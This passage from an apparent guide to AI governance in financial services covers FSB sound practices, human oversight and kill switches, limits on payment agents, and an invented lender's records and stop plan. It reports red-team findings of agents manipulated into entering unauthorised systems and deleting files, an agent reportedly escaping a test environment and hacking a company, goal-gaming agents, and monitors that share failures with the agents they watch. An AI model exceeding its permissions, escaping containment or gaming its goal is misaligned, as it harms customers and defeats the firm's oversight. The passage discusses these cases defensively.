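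JPMorgan's experience supports the emphasis on rigour over structure, because its Model Review Group was separate from the traders and still failed. By contrast, a case study in the FSB's June draft describes a large bank that tested a machine learning model for its trading business and found that it did not consistently outperform the existing one. The training data also did not represent the conditions in which the bank would use the model. The bank acted on these findings and kept the old model.

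But JPMorgan's experience also shows the danger of the exception for urgent business needs, because the Chief Investment Office could have called its wish for a lower risk figure one. A bank decides for itself what is urgent and which models are immaterial, and the people who want to use a model have an interest in the answer. Organisational structure is a crude measure of independence, but an examiner can check it before anything goes wrong. Rigour is harder to assess in advance, and the clearest evidence that a practice was unsafe is often the loss it caused.

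The case for treating low-risk models lightly is strong, but it does not justify leaving every agent out of the guidance, because an agent that can move customers' money is not low-risk. Guidance on such a new technology would have gone out of date quickly, as the agencies feared. The FSB accepted that risk when it issued a draft in June 2026, which it had revised by October.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

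The FSB's draft contained 12 "sound practices" for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Four cover firm-wide governance, and eight cover individual uses of AI, from the first risk assessment to managing outside suppliers. The FSB published the final report on 15 October 2026, with revisions on agents, documentation, transparency and third parties, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

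The practices are voluntary. In the draft, the FSB calls them a menu and says they are not meant to set an international standard or replace local law. A large bank that uses AI in critical functions may need all of them, while a small firm with a low-risk tool may need only a few. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), still expects the practices to affect how supervisors work, because they bring together what major regulators were already starting to ask for. An international bank with several supervisors may also find it simpler to adopt one demanding set of controls everywhere.

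### From approving each decision to switching off

The June draft describes six common forms of human oversight. Imagine an AI agent that investigates customers' complaints about card payments and issues refunds.

| Form | What people do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every refund before the agent pays it | Errors they accept because they are hurried or trust the agent |
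| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary, for instance when the agent has low confidence | Confident mistakes |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from other software that watches the agent | Mistakes that the other software doesn't recognise |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much freedom the agent has and review its overall effect | Individual errors |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the agent | Refunds the agent has already paid |
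| Contestability | Consider appeals from customers | Errors that customers don't notice, or that benefit them |

The first suits decisions in which accuracy matters more than speed, and the FSB's example is approving a health insurance claim. The FSB intends human-in-command for highly autonomous systems, such as agents. A firm can combine several forms, and probably should for refunds, because the forms fail in different ways.

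The FSB's kill switch can range from the complete shutdown that firms use for trading algorithms to what the FSB calls graduated degradation, in which a system moves from autonomous to human operation. In the refund example, staff might first lower the largest refund the agent can pay by itself, then require a person to approve all refunds, then let the agent read files but not act, and finally switch it off.

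A gradual shutdown gives staff time to take over, but only if there are enough of them. If an agent handles 20,000 complaints a day and staff can handle 2,000, stopping the agent adds 18,000 a day to the backlog. In the final report, DIGIT lists workforce deskilling as a risk. A firm that has lost the people who know how to investigate a disputed payment may hesitate to use its kill switch, even when it should. The FSB recommends that firms plan for the failure of any outside supplier they rely on for high-risk uses, for example by being able to provide the service manually.

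### Agents that move money

The draft recommends stricter controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds. One or two people might have to approve any payment above a certain value. The firm might also deny the agent direct access to the payment system, so that the agent can only prepare payments for a person to send. Either way, the firm should keep an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

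A firm needs to limit the total that an agent can pay to one customer and to all customers in a day, as well as the size of each payment. Suppose the agent may pay refunds of up to £200 without approval, and a fraudster persuades it to issue 50 refunds of £190. He receives £9,500 without triggering a check. The limits must be in the payment system, where the agent cannot change them, and not just in its instructions. Knight Capital's account limit had no effect in 2012 because it could not block orders.

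Agents need tight limits on access as well. The FSB applies the principle of least privilege, under which an agent and any agents it creates get only the permissions they need for the task. It also suggests watching for an agent that queries more databases or customer records than its task requires, which may be the first sign that it has strayed from that task.

### What the final text changed

The FSB's June draft already included human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). In the final version, the FSB calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more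 human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB said it had strengthened its advice because of feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the distinct risks of agents.

A specific trigger for human approval is more useful to a supervisor than a general promise of oversight. If a firm's policy requires a person to approve any refund above £200 or any change to a customer's address, an examiner can search the logs for cases where an AI agent acted without that approval. If the policy only says that the firm supervises its agents "appropriately", she can only debate what that means.

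The FSB also withdrew a suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now tells them to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Like an employee, an agent needs an identity, a defined job and limited access to systems. But an employee who receives an absurd instruction will usually question it, and knows she could lose her job for dishonesty. Employees also tend to make different mistakes, while a thousand copies of an agent may all make the same one at once. Calling an agent an employee could also encourage a firm to blame it, when only the firm and its managers can answer to a supervisor.

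In November 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI*. It sets out expectations for financial firms, and for technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. The FCA is also adopting the technology and says it is becoming an "agentic regulator", according to LawFuel.

### Whether a person should approve every decision

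Regulators disagree on how much weight to give human-in-the-loop approval. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the FSB said keeping overall accountability for a system may matter more than having a person approve each decision.

Having staff check only some of the agent's refunds is more practical than having them check all 20,000 a day. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about 667 hours a day, the work of 95 people. Under such pressure, staff would probably approve almost everything, and experiments on human review give little reason to expect that they would catch many errors. If only 3% of refunds trigger a check, about 14 people can spend ten minutes on each of those 600.

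Some regulators and firms are also considering using AI to monitor other AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one system assesses another's performance. They described this in a toolkit that the International Organization of Securities Commissions, their global association, completed on 25 May 2026. The FSB's draft accepted that AI may do most of the monitoring, but firms and individuals would remain ultimately accountable.

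Suppose the agent makes 100 wrong refunds a day, and the monitor detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the agent's correct decisions. Staff receive about 290 alerts, of which nearly a third are real errors. That is a much higher share than among the warnings Citigroup's traders had learned to dismiss. But if the monitor runs on the same vendor's model as the agent, both may fail on the same kinds of cases. The monitor might then miss 75 of the 100 errors, and a firm that had tested it only on other kinds of error would not know.

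Accountability gives a manager a reason to design good controls, but it does not stop a particular payment. A senior manager who is answerable for the refund agent cannot know at 3 a.m. that it is emptying an account. Most refunds are small and a firm can correct them later, so checking samples and watching the totals is usually enough. A payment of £500,000 to a new recipient may be impossible to recover, so a ten-minute delay is justified. The final FSB text reflects this distinction better than a general rule for or against human approval would.

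### When the software chooses its own steps

Agents make all three of the supervisors' usual questions harder to answer. A committee that approves a credit model knows that it will produce an estimate for each applicant. When the committee approves an agent, it accepts a goal, a set of tools and some limits, and the agent chooses the steps. The approval therefore has to specify the task, what the agent may do and what it must never do. According to the FSB, some banks now "certify" agents, meaning that they review an agent and approve it for use within defined boundaries. The supervisor can then ask who set those boundaries if the agent does harm within them, and who was supposed to enforce them if it goes outside them.

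Approving agents separately can miss risks that arise when they are combined. Suppose one committee approves an agent that can change a customer's address, and another approves an agent that can send a replacement card to the address on file. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but a fraudster who deceives the first agent could receive a working card from the second, a possibility neither committee considered. The FSB suggests testing how agents interact before and after launch.

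Validators can compare a credit model's predicted defaults with actual ones. With an agent, they also have to judge whether it reached its goal in an acceptable way, since an agent told to reduce a backlog of complaints could do so by refunding everyone who complained. The FSB considers the assessment of agents "a live area of research". It would prefer standards for acceptable performance to be set in advance, but acknowledges that this may be harder for agents.

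Errors also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will make at least one error in nearly 10% of 100-step tasks, assuming that errors are independent. It may notice and correct some of them, but a validator who tested only single steps would think the agent far more reliable than it is.

An agent can pass a large test of whole tasks and still produce many serious failures when used at high volume. If it completes 300 test tasks without a serious failure, a validator can be about 95% confident that its true rate of serious failure is below 1%. At 20,000 tasks a day, that still allows up to 200 serious failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the validator would need about 30,000 tests without a serious failure. Both figures assume that the test cases resemble real ones, but fraudsters look for cases that nobody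 tested.

Firms therefore also use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. DIGIT describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found that testers could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A test environment may also fail to contain an agent. The Express Tribune reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from one in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

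Someone has to notice that an agent has gone wrong before they can stop it. Knight's unwanted trades appeared in an account within seconds, but an agent can pursue the wrong goal through a series of actions that each look normal. The FSB's June draft warned that staff might not know this was happening or be able to intervene quickly. It recommends monitoring and documenting an agent's important intermediate steps, including the reasoning at each decision. The record of what the agent did is better evidence than its stated reasons, because an AI system's explanation of a choice does not always match what caused it.

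Halting the agent may also leave a task half done. If it has closed a customer's old account but not yet opened the new one, her salary cannot be deposited. Staff need to know which tasks were in progress and how to finish or reverse each one. They must also withdraw the passwords and permissions of the agent and any other agents it has started, because stopping one program does not necessarily stop the rest. The person authorised to stop the refund agent may work in customer service, while only the technology department can revoke access to the payment system. Unless the firm has agreed in advance who calls whom, the agent will keep paying refunds while staff work out whom to contact.

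## What a firm can have on file before anything goes wrong, as of December 2026

Before launch, a firm can put together a file that lists whom to call and covers much of what a supervisor will later ask, and then keep it up to date. The British lender in this example is invented, as are its supplier, dates and figures. It makes unsecured loans through a website that is open day and night, and its software decides 2,000 applications a day and refuses about 40%.

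The software also checks for false statements about income. Every applicant states a monthly income, which the credit model uses. For 9% of applicants, the lender buys a second figure from a supplier with access to payroll records. If one figure is more than double the other, the software refuses the application under a fixed rule. This normally happens about nine times a day.

### The approval record

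The lender's credit committee approved the system on 23 February 2026.

| Entry | What the committee recorded |
|---|---|
| Version | Credit model 4.2 with rule set 17 |
| Permitted use | Unsecured loans of £1,000 to £15,000 to UK residents who apply online |
| Evidence seen | The validation report of 9 February, the results of the data checks, a comparison of approval rates between groups, and the supplier's description of its income figure |
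| Condition | Unless a frequent check on the income rule is running by 30 April, the rule switches off |
| Dissent | The head of complaints wanted staff to look at each income mismatch before the lender refused anyone. The others disagreed because they thought most mismatches were attempted fraud |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027, after which staff must confirm every refusal |

The version covers the fixed rules as well as the model, since either can refuse people. The condition is stronger than JPMorgan's in 2012, because the committee decided in advance what would happen if nobody did the work. Without the two sentences recording the dissent, a supervisor could not tell whether the committee had knowingly accepted the danger or had never thought of it.

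### Data checks, open findings and logs

For each data feed, the file names an owner and lists the checks, their latest results and what staff must do if one fails. Three checks cover the supplier's income figure. Staff compare 30 of the figures with payslips once a month. Software confirms that each figure is a number between £0 and £100,000 when it arrives. An analyst calculates the population stability index once a week to look for drift. A fault that starts just after the weekly calculation could still go unnoticed for days, so the committee asked for a more frequent check. Software now counts the applicants who have failed the income rule every three hours.

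The validators found the model fit for use but left two findings open. First, they could not test how the supplier calculates income, because the supplier withheld its method. Second, the developers' sample contained only 310 loans to people under 21, of which 19 had defaulted. The true default rate for such borrowers could plausibly be from 4% to 9%, too wide a range to check the model's estimates against. Each finding has an owner, a deadline and a restriction that applies until the owner resolves it. The restriction for the second finding is that staff review every refusal of an applicant under 21.

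The change log covers the model, the rules, the cut-off and the data feeds. For each change, it lists who requested, tested, approved and installed it, and when. After each installation, a second person confirms that every server runs the same version, a step that Knight Capital lacked. The log has a separate section for suppliers' changes, which can alter the lender's decisions even when the lender has changed nothing.

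For each application, the decision log contains:

- the time, the versions of the model and rules, and the version number that the supplier sends with its figure
- the inputs exactly as they arrived, and the variables that the software calculated from them
- the estimate, the cut-off and every rule that the application failed
- the decision, the reasons in the letter, and the name and reasons of anyone who overruled the software

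At 20 kilobytes per application, this comes to about 15 gigabytes a year, less than an ordinary phone can hold.

### The stop plan

The stop plan begins with measurable triggers, such as ten failures of the income rule within three hours. About one failure is normal in that time, so chance alone would practically never produce ten.

The lender counts refusals separately for each rule because a trigger based on all refusals would work much less well. In three hours the lender receives about 250 applications and refuses about 100, but chance often moves the number of refusals by eight or more. If a fault added 15 wrong refusals, an alert set at 115 would have only about an even chance of catching it at the first check. The alert would also go off about twice a week when nothing was wrong.

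The plan names a holder of stop authority and a deputy for every hour of the week. Eight trained people take turns, so each is holder for one week in eight and deputy for another. An alert goes to the holder's phone and, after ten minutes without an answer, to the deputy's. The chief executive has stated in writing that either may act without the consent of the lending business. The head of lending can object afterwards but cannot reverse the decision.

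The holder can choose among three levels. At the first, applications that fail a suspect rule go to staff and the rest continue as normal. At the second, staff check every refusal. At the third, the website stops giving decisions. The lender has 12 underwriters who can each handle about 42 applications a day, or 504 in all. That is easily enough for the 180 applicants a day for whom the lender buys an income figure. But there are 800 refusals a day, so at the second level the queue would grow by nearly 300 applications daily. The plan therefore includes a message telling applicants how long to expect to wait, and an agreement with an agency for temporary staff.

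Before the lender restarts automatic refusals, staff must find the cause of the fault and test the repair on stored applications, including those that went wrong. A validator who did not work on the repair must also agree to the restart. Staff then check a random sample of refusals on the first day.

The lender has tested the plan three times in 2026.

| Drill | Minutes to answer the alert | Minutes to decide | Minutes to switch | Total |
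|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 11 February, 10:00, announced | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| Sunday 17 May, 02:00, unannounced | 52 | 9 | 31 | 92 |
| Sunday 20 September, 03:00, unannounced | 8 | 7 | 10 | 25 |

The May drill was the most useful because it showed that the holder's phone number was out of date and that the engineer on duty lacked permission to change the rules. The lender corrected both and set the software to move to the first level by itself if neither the holder nor the deputy answers within 20 minutes. A supervisor should find these results more convincing than three quick successes on weekday mornings.

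### A supplier changes one field

From 00:00 on Saturday 21 November 2026, the supplier sends yearly income in the field that used to contain monthly income. For an applicant who truthfully stated £2,400 a month, it sends £28,800. The software still treats this figure as monthly, so she appears to earn 12 times what she stated. The check on arrival accepts the figure because it is within the permitted range. The income rule then refuses her application as a suspected false statement.

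The lender buys the figure for 180 applicants a day, and all of them now fail the rule. The lender would have refused 60 of them anyway. The other 120, or 6% of all applications, should have received loans. If applications arrive evenly over 24 hours, the software wrongly refuses five people an hour.

At 03:00 the scheduled count shows about 22 failures, and the holder's phone rings. By then the software has wrongly refused about 15 people. If the holder and the engineer take 25 minutes, as they did in September, it wrongly refuses two more. Without the count, the lender might learn of the fault only from complaints, which its staff start reading on Monday. If they worked out the cause by the end of that day, three days after the change, there would already have been 360 wrong refusals.

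But few people apply for loans in the middle of the night. If applications arrive at a quarter of the average rate, the count at 03:00 is five or six, which is below the trigger, and the alert comes at a later check. Fewer people are harmed in the meantime, but the lender should set a lower threshold for the night.

The engineer checks the change log and finds that the lender has not changed its own software for nine days. The decision log shows a new version number from the supplier, starting with the first application that failed. She therefore has no reason to remove working code, the mistake that made Knight's losses worse. In the morning, staff find that the supplier had e-mailed notice of the change on 2 November to an employee who had since left.

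The lender can also use the decision log to correct its mistakes. The log lists about 25 people who failed the rule before the holder acted. Staff divide the supplier's figures by 12, rerun the applications through version 4.2, and find the 17 people who should have had loans.

| Supervisor's question | Record that answers it | Gap that would leave it unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved refusing people on this figure? | The approval record, including the dissent | The committee approved the model but nobody approved the rule |
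| Who checked the figure? | The data checks and the validators' first finding | The lender accepted the supplier's description without checking it |
| What changed, and when? | The change log and the supplier's version numbers | The lender logs only its own changes |
| Who could stop the refusals? | The rota, the record of the alert and the drill results | The plan names a department but no person |
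| Whom did the fault harm? | The decision log | The lender keeps its decisions but not the inputs or the rules that applicants failed |

Over three days, the lender would have refused about 2,760 people. Without the inputs, it could not pick out the 360 among them and would have to ask all 2,760 to apply again.

### Reviewing the whole process

Explaining the credit model would not have helped anyone understand this failure, because the model worked correctly. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that research on accountability has concentrated too much on making models explainable, when problems often start with what people use a model for or assume about it. They propose that organisations aim for "reviewability", which means dividing the whole decision-making process into its technical and human parts and deciding what to record about each, so that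 others can review both single decisions and the process.

The idea comes from English administrative law. A judge reviewing a public body's decision may examine how officials reached it, including what they did beforehand, as well as the result. Cobbe and colleagues think that private firms would benefit from taking the same broad view of a system, from its conception to the investigation of its effects, though they do not think that firms should have to meet the legal standards for public bodies.

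They also describe "unwitting opacity", when people don't record something because it doesn't occur to them that it matters. The supplier's e-mail is a good example. Nobody hid it, but a log designed by software engineers might well have had no place for it.

Too much information can hide the important facts. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish firms that bury them deliberately from those that haven't considered what the reader needs. TSB's board had 972 pages before the bank's 2018 migration, but not the supplier's letter. The invented lender starts its file with a two-page index arranged by question, much like the table above, and puts the detail after it. An applicant, a validator and a supervisor need different parts of the file, so the lender also prepares a short explanation for applicants.

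Cobbe and colleagues argue for reviewability on conceptual grounds and do not measure whether it reduces errors. The failure at the invented lender illustrates their argument well but is not evidence for it.

### What makes a record credible

Records made at the time are more credible, and firms cannot add them later. The alert at 03:00 has an automatic timestamp, and the holder's reason for acting, "22 income failures, normal is 1", took ten seconds to type. In TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the lawyer Tamara Raoufi similarly urges firms to build accountability and auditability into AI from the start.

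The lender also has to protect its records from later changes. One method uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The lender calculates the fingerprint of each record from the record itself and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint(n) = H(record(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

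Altering one old record therefore changes every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so each night the lender sends the latest fingerprint to its internal auditors and to an outside company. If anyone then rewrote the log, its fingerprints would no longer match those copies. A match proves only that nobody has altered the record since the copies were sent, not that the entries were true when someone typed them.

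Records must identify the exact version of the model, and a label such as "4.2" is not enough because a developer may correct a small mistake and keep the same number. The lender stores fingerprints of the approved model's code, weights and rules with the approval, and the software records the fingerprints of what it is running in each decision log entry. If the two sets differ, the software is running something the committee did not approve.

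Finally, an outsider should be able to reconstruct an old decision from the file alone. Every quarter, an auditor who has never worked on the system picks 50 past applications at random, runs the stored inputs through the stored version of the software and compares the results with the estimates, decisions and letters on file. If all 50 match, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the records would fail the test. The test checks whether the log is complete, but not whether the decisions were right, since the software would repeat the 17 wrong refusals exactly.

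### Lists from regulators and industry

Much of the lender's file corresponds to a list in the FSB's June 2026 draft of what firms can record about each use of AI. The list includes:

- the underlying model, the reason for choosing it, its approved and prohibited uses, and whether the firm built it, bought it or used open-source tools
- how material and risky the use is, the safeguards, and the business lines, regions, products and customers it affects
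- the main assumptions and limitations, the data sources, and who is accountable
- its stage of development or use, and any other systems or suppliers it depends on
- findings from validation, testing and monitoring, and relevant information from suppliers

The entry on dependencies would be especially useful on that Saturday morning. If the lender's debt collection software uses the same income figure, it has had the same fault since midnight, and the lender could find this out in minutes by searching the inventory. The list does not mention dissent, an expiry date or a log of every decision, all of which the invented lender adds.

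For generative AI and agents, the FSB suggests that a firm might also keep each version of its prompts, the instructions it gives the model, so that staff can return to an earlier one, and log the model's settings and written reasoning. Some banks' inventories list the tools each agent can use and the guardrails around it. Large international banks tend to have dedicated inventory software that can track approvals and unresolved problems. The FSB reports that some banks with few uses of AI use spreadsheets instead, which is reasonable if somebody controls who can edit them.

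In 2023, Singapore's central bank convened Project MindForge, a group of financial firms, industry associations, and technology and consulting companies. In March 2026 the project produced the AI Risk Management Toolkit, which is meant to help firms put risk management into practice. The FSB cites the toolkit in a passage on skills, which range from basic AI literacy for all staff to specialised expertise for risk managers. The stop plan depends on such skills, because someone woken at 03:00 has to know what an income-rule alert means and which of the three levels to choose.

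British firms can also compare their files with the examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published in October 2026. The regulator drew these from supervision, contact with the industry and its own testing programmes. According to Latham & Watkins, a law firm whose analysis appears in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and vulnerable customers and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The approval record and the rota are the obvious evidence for governance and accountability, and the fallback and the drills are relevant to operational resilience.

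Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) recommends that firms document how they correct problems as well as how they test. The invented lender would therefore keep the letters it sent to the 17 applicants and the results of their new assessments.

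The examples do not amount to a checklist, and they could not easily be much more specific, because firms use AI for such different purposes. A tool that summarises meetings, for instance, does not need staff on call at night to stop it. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone says insurers will have to distinguish between uses and choose suitable controls for each.

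### Paperwork without control

Many people who have worked in a large firm will suspect, with good reason, that such a file would soon become a collection of forms that nobody reads. JPMorgan had a written approval with a list of improvements in 2012, and Citigroup had years of critical audit reports before its erroneous sales in 2022. Completing a template can also make managers feel that they have dealt with a risk.

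The best way to keep the records from being neglected is to connect them to the system, so that neglect has a consequence. At the invented lender, the income rule switches off if the committee's condition is not met, and staff have to confirm every refusal if the approval expires. Someone in the business will then notice a neglected file because the work gets slower. An examiner can also test the file in a day by picking one old refusal to reconstruct and calling, at night, the number listed for the person who can stop the system. Ropes & Gray advises firms to be able to show how their AI governance operates in practice, and these two tests do that much better than a policy document.

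### What a small firm can afford

The file saves the lender money as well as protecting applicants. Suppose each wrongly refused applicant wanted the £8,000 loan described at the start, with a 6% risk of default. The lender's expected profit on each loan is £280, so finding the fault after three hours instead of three days saves about £97,000 on 345 loans. A lender that decides only 20 applications a day would save less than £1,000, too little to justify the same monitoring, though the harm to each refused applicant would be just as great.

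A small lender can use simpler controls. It would buy the supplier's figure for about two applicants a day, so a member of staff could look at every mismatch before refusing anyone, as the head of complaints proposed. At this size, that costs almost nothing. If the firm has nobody to answer a phone at night, the software can hold all refusals until the morning. The approval record can fit on a page, and the firm may need only a few such files. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that almost half of the firms in the 2026 British survey had ten or fewer AI systems.

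Validation is harder to scale down, because a small lender's model can be as complicated as a large lender's. The lender may have to hire an outside validator, choose a simpler model or let software approve loans but not refuse them.

### Suppliers that withhold information

The invented supplier would not explain how it calculates income, and real firms have similar problems. In the British survey, 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built, more than three times the share that did so for suppliers' systems. Wraight adds that 54% had difficulty applying model risk management principles to suppliers' models, and that 34% considered limited transparency a major constraint on using such systems.

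A lender can check a supplier's figures without knowing the supplier's method. Suppose an employee agrees to be a test case, and the lender asks the supplier for her income every hour. The lender knows she earns £2,400 a month, so an answer of £28,800 immediately reveals the change. At 50p a request, this costs £12 a day, and it would have caught the fault within an hour, after at most about five wrong refusals. The lender should have had this check, which is better than the three-hourly count.

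The lender can also ask for contract terms such as 30 days' notice of any change, sent to an address that several people read. The FSB recommends contracts that require timely information when a vendor controls a system's versions and settings. A large supplier may refuse such terms to a small customer, in which case the lender should record the refusal and limit its reliance on the product, for example by never automatically rejecting an applicant because of the supplier's figure.

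Financial firms remain responsible for their own checks on suppliers, including suppliers that regulators oversee. The Treasury has designated four technology companies, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, as critical third parties, and regulators were due to start overseeing their resilience in July 2026. A company that sells income figures to lenders is unlikely to be important enough to be designated.

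### Privacy and the decision log

The log holds financial details from 730,000 applications a year, many of them submitted by people who never became customers, and it would be valuable to a thief. Data protection law requires a firm to keep no more personal data than it needs, and to keep it no longer than necessary. Logs of AI systems that talk with customers are an even greater concern, because people may mention an illness or a divorce that has nothing to do with the loan.

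The invented lender stores only the inputs its software used, and keeps names and addresses in a separate database. Staff must record a reason for connecting the two. The lender keeps refused applications for six years, the usual time limit for many civil claims in England, and then has to delete them.

Removing an old record would break the chain of fingerprints that protects the log from changes, so the lender makes old applications unreadable instead. It encrypts each application with a separate key and calculates the fingerprint from the encrypted version. After six years it destroys the key, which leaves the chain intact but means nobody can read the application. This only works if the lender also destroys every copy of the key, including those in its backups.

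### Records as evidence against the firm

The dissent in the approval record would help a lawyer acting for the refused applicants. The lender's own head of complaints had warned against automatic refusals. Her proposal would have required staff to look at about nine applications a day, or an hour and a half of work at ten minutes each. The committee rejected it for a reason that looks weak after the failure.

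Leaving out the dissent would not improve the decision, and other evidence of the dissent would probably survive in e-mails and people's memories. Missing records can also damage a firm. Massachusetts built much of its case against Earnest on the lack of tests and certificates. Without documents from the time, a senior manager will find it very hard to show that she took reasonable steps. The lender's file shows that the committee required another control when it rejected the proposal, and that this control limited the harm.

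People may write less honestly if they expect a court to read their records. A validator may describe a serious weakness as "an area for enhancement", and a committee may argue about a model by telephone and record only the agreement in the minutes. A firm can discourage this by treating open findings as normal and by keeping legal advice separate from the file. If supervisors mainly punish faults that firms have written down, other firms will learn to write down less. But supervisors cannot excuse a firm that recorded a serious fault and then did nothing about it.

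### Whether such files reduce harm

No published study seems to have compared how often lenders with such files and lenders without them wrongly refuse applicants. The best evidence comes from individual cases. Goldman Sachs could explain its Apple Card decisions because it had kept the data, and Knight's staff lost time because they had no procedure for disconnecting a router. These cases make it plausible that a decision log speeds up redress and that a stop plan shortens a failure. They are much weaker evidence that the approval record prevents failures, because a careful firm is likely both to keep good records and to make fewer mistakes.

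The FCA's AI Live Testing programme, in which firms try out AI systems with the regulator's support, may provide some more evidence. The FCA planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms and promised to publish an evaluation after about 12 months. The evaluation is unlikely to show whether better records reduce harm to customers, because so few firms are taking part and all of them volunteered.

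Even a large study would have difficulty showing whether complete files prevent faults. If 100 lenders with complete files had 80 serious faults in a year and 100 lenders without them had 100, chance alone could easily explain the difference. Better records also help a firm find faults it would otherwise miss, so lenders with complete files might report more of them. A better measure would be the time from the start of a fault to its discovery, which regulators could collect from incident reports, but firms without a change log often cannot say when a fault began.
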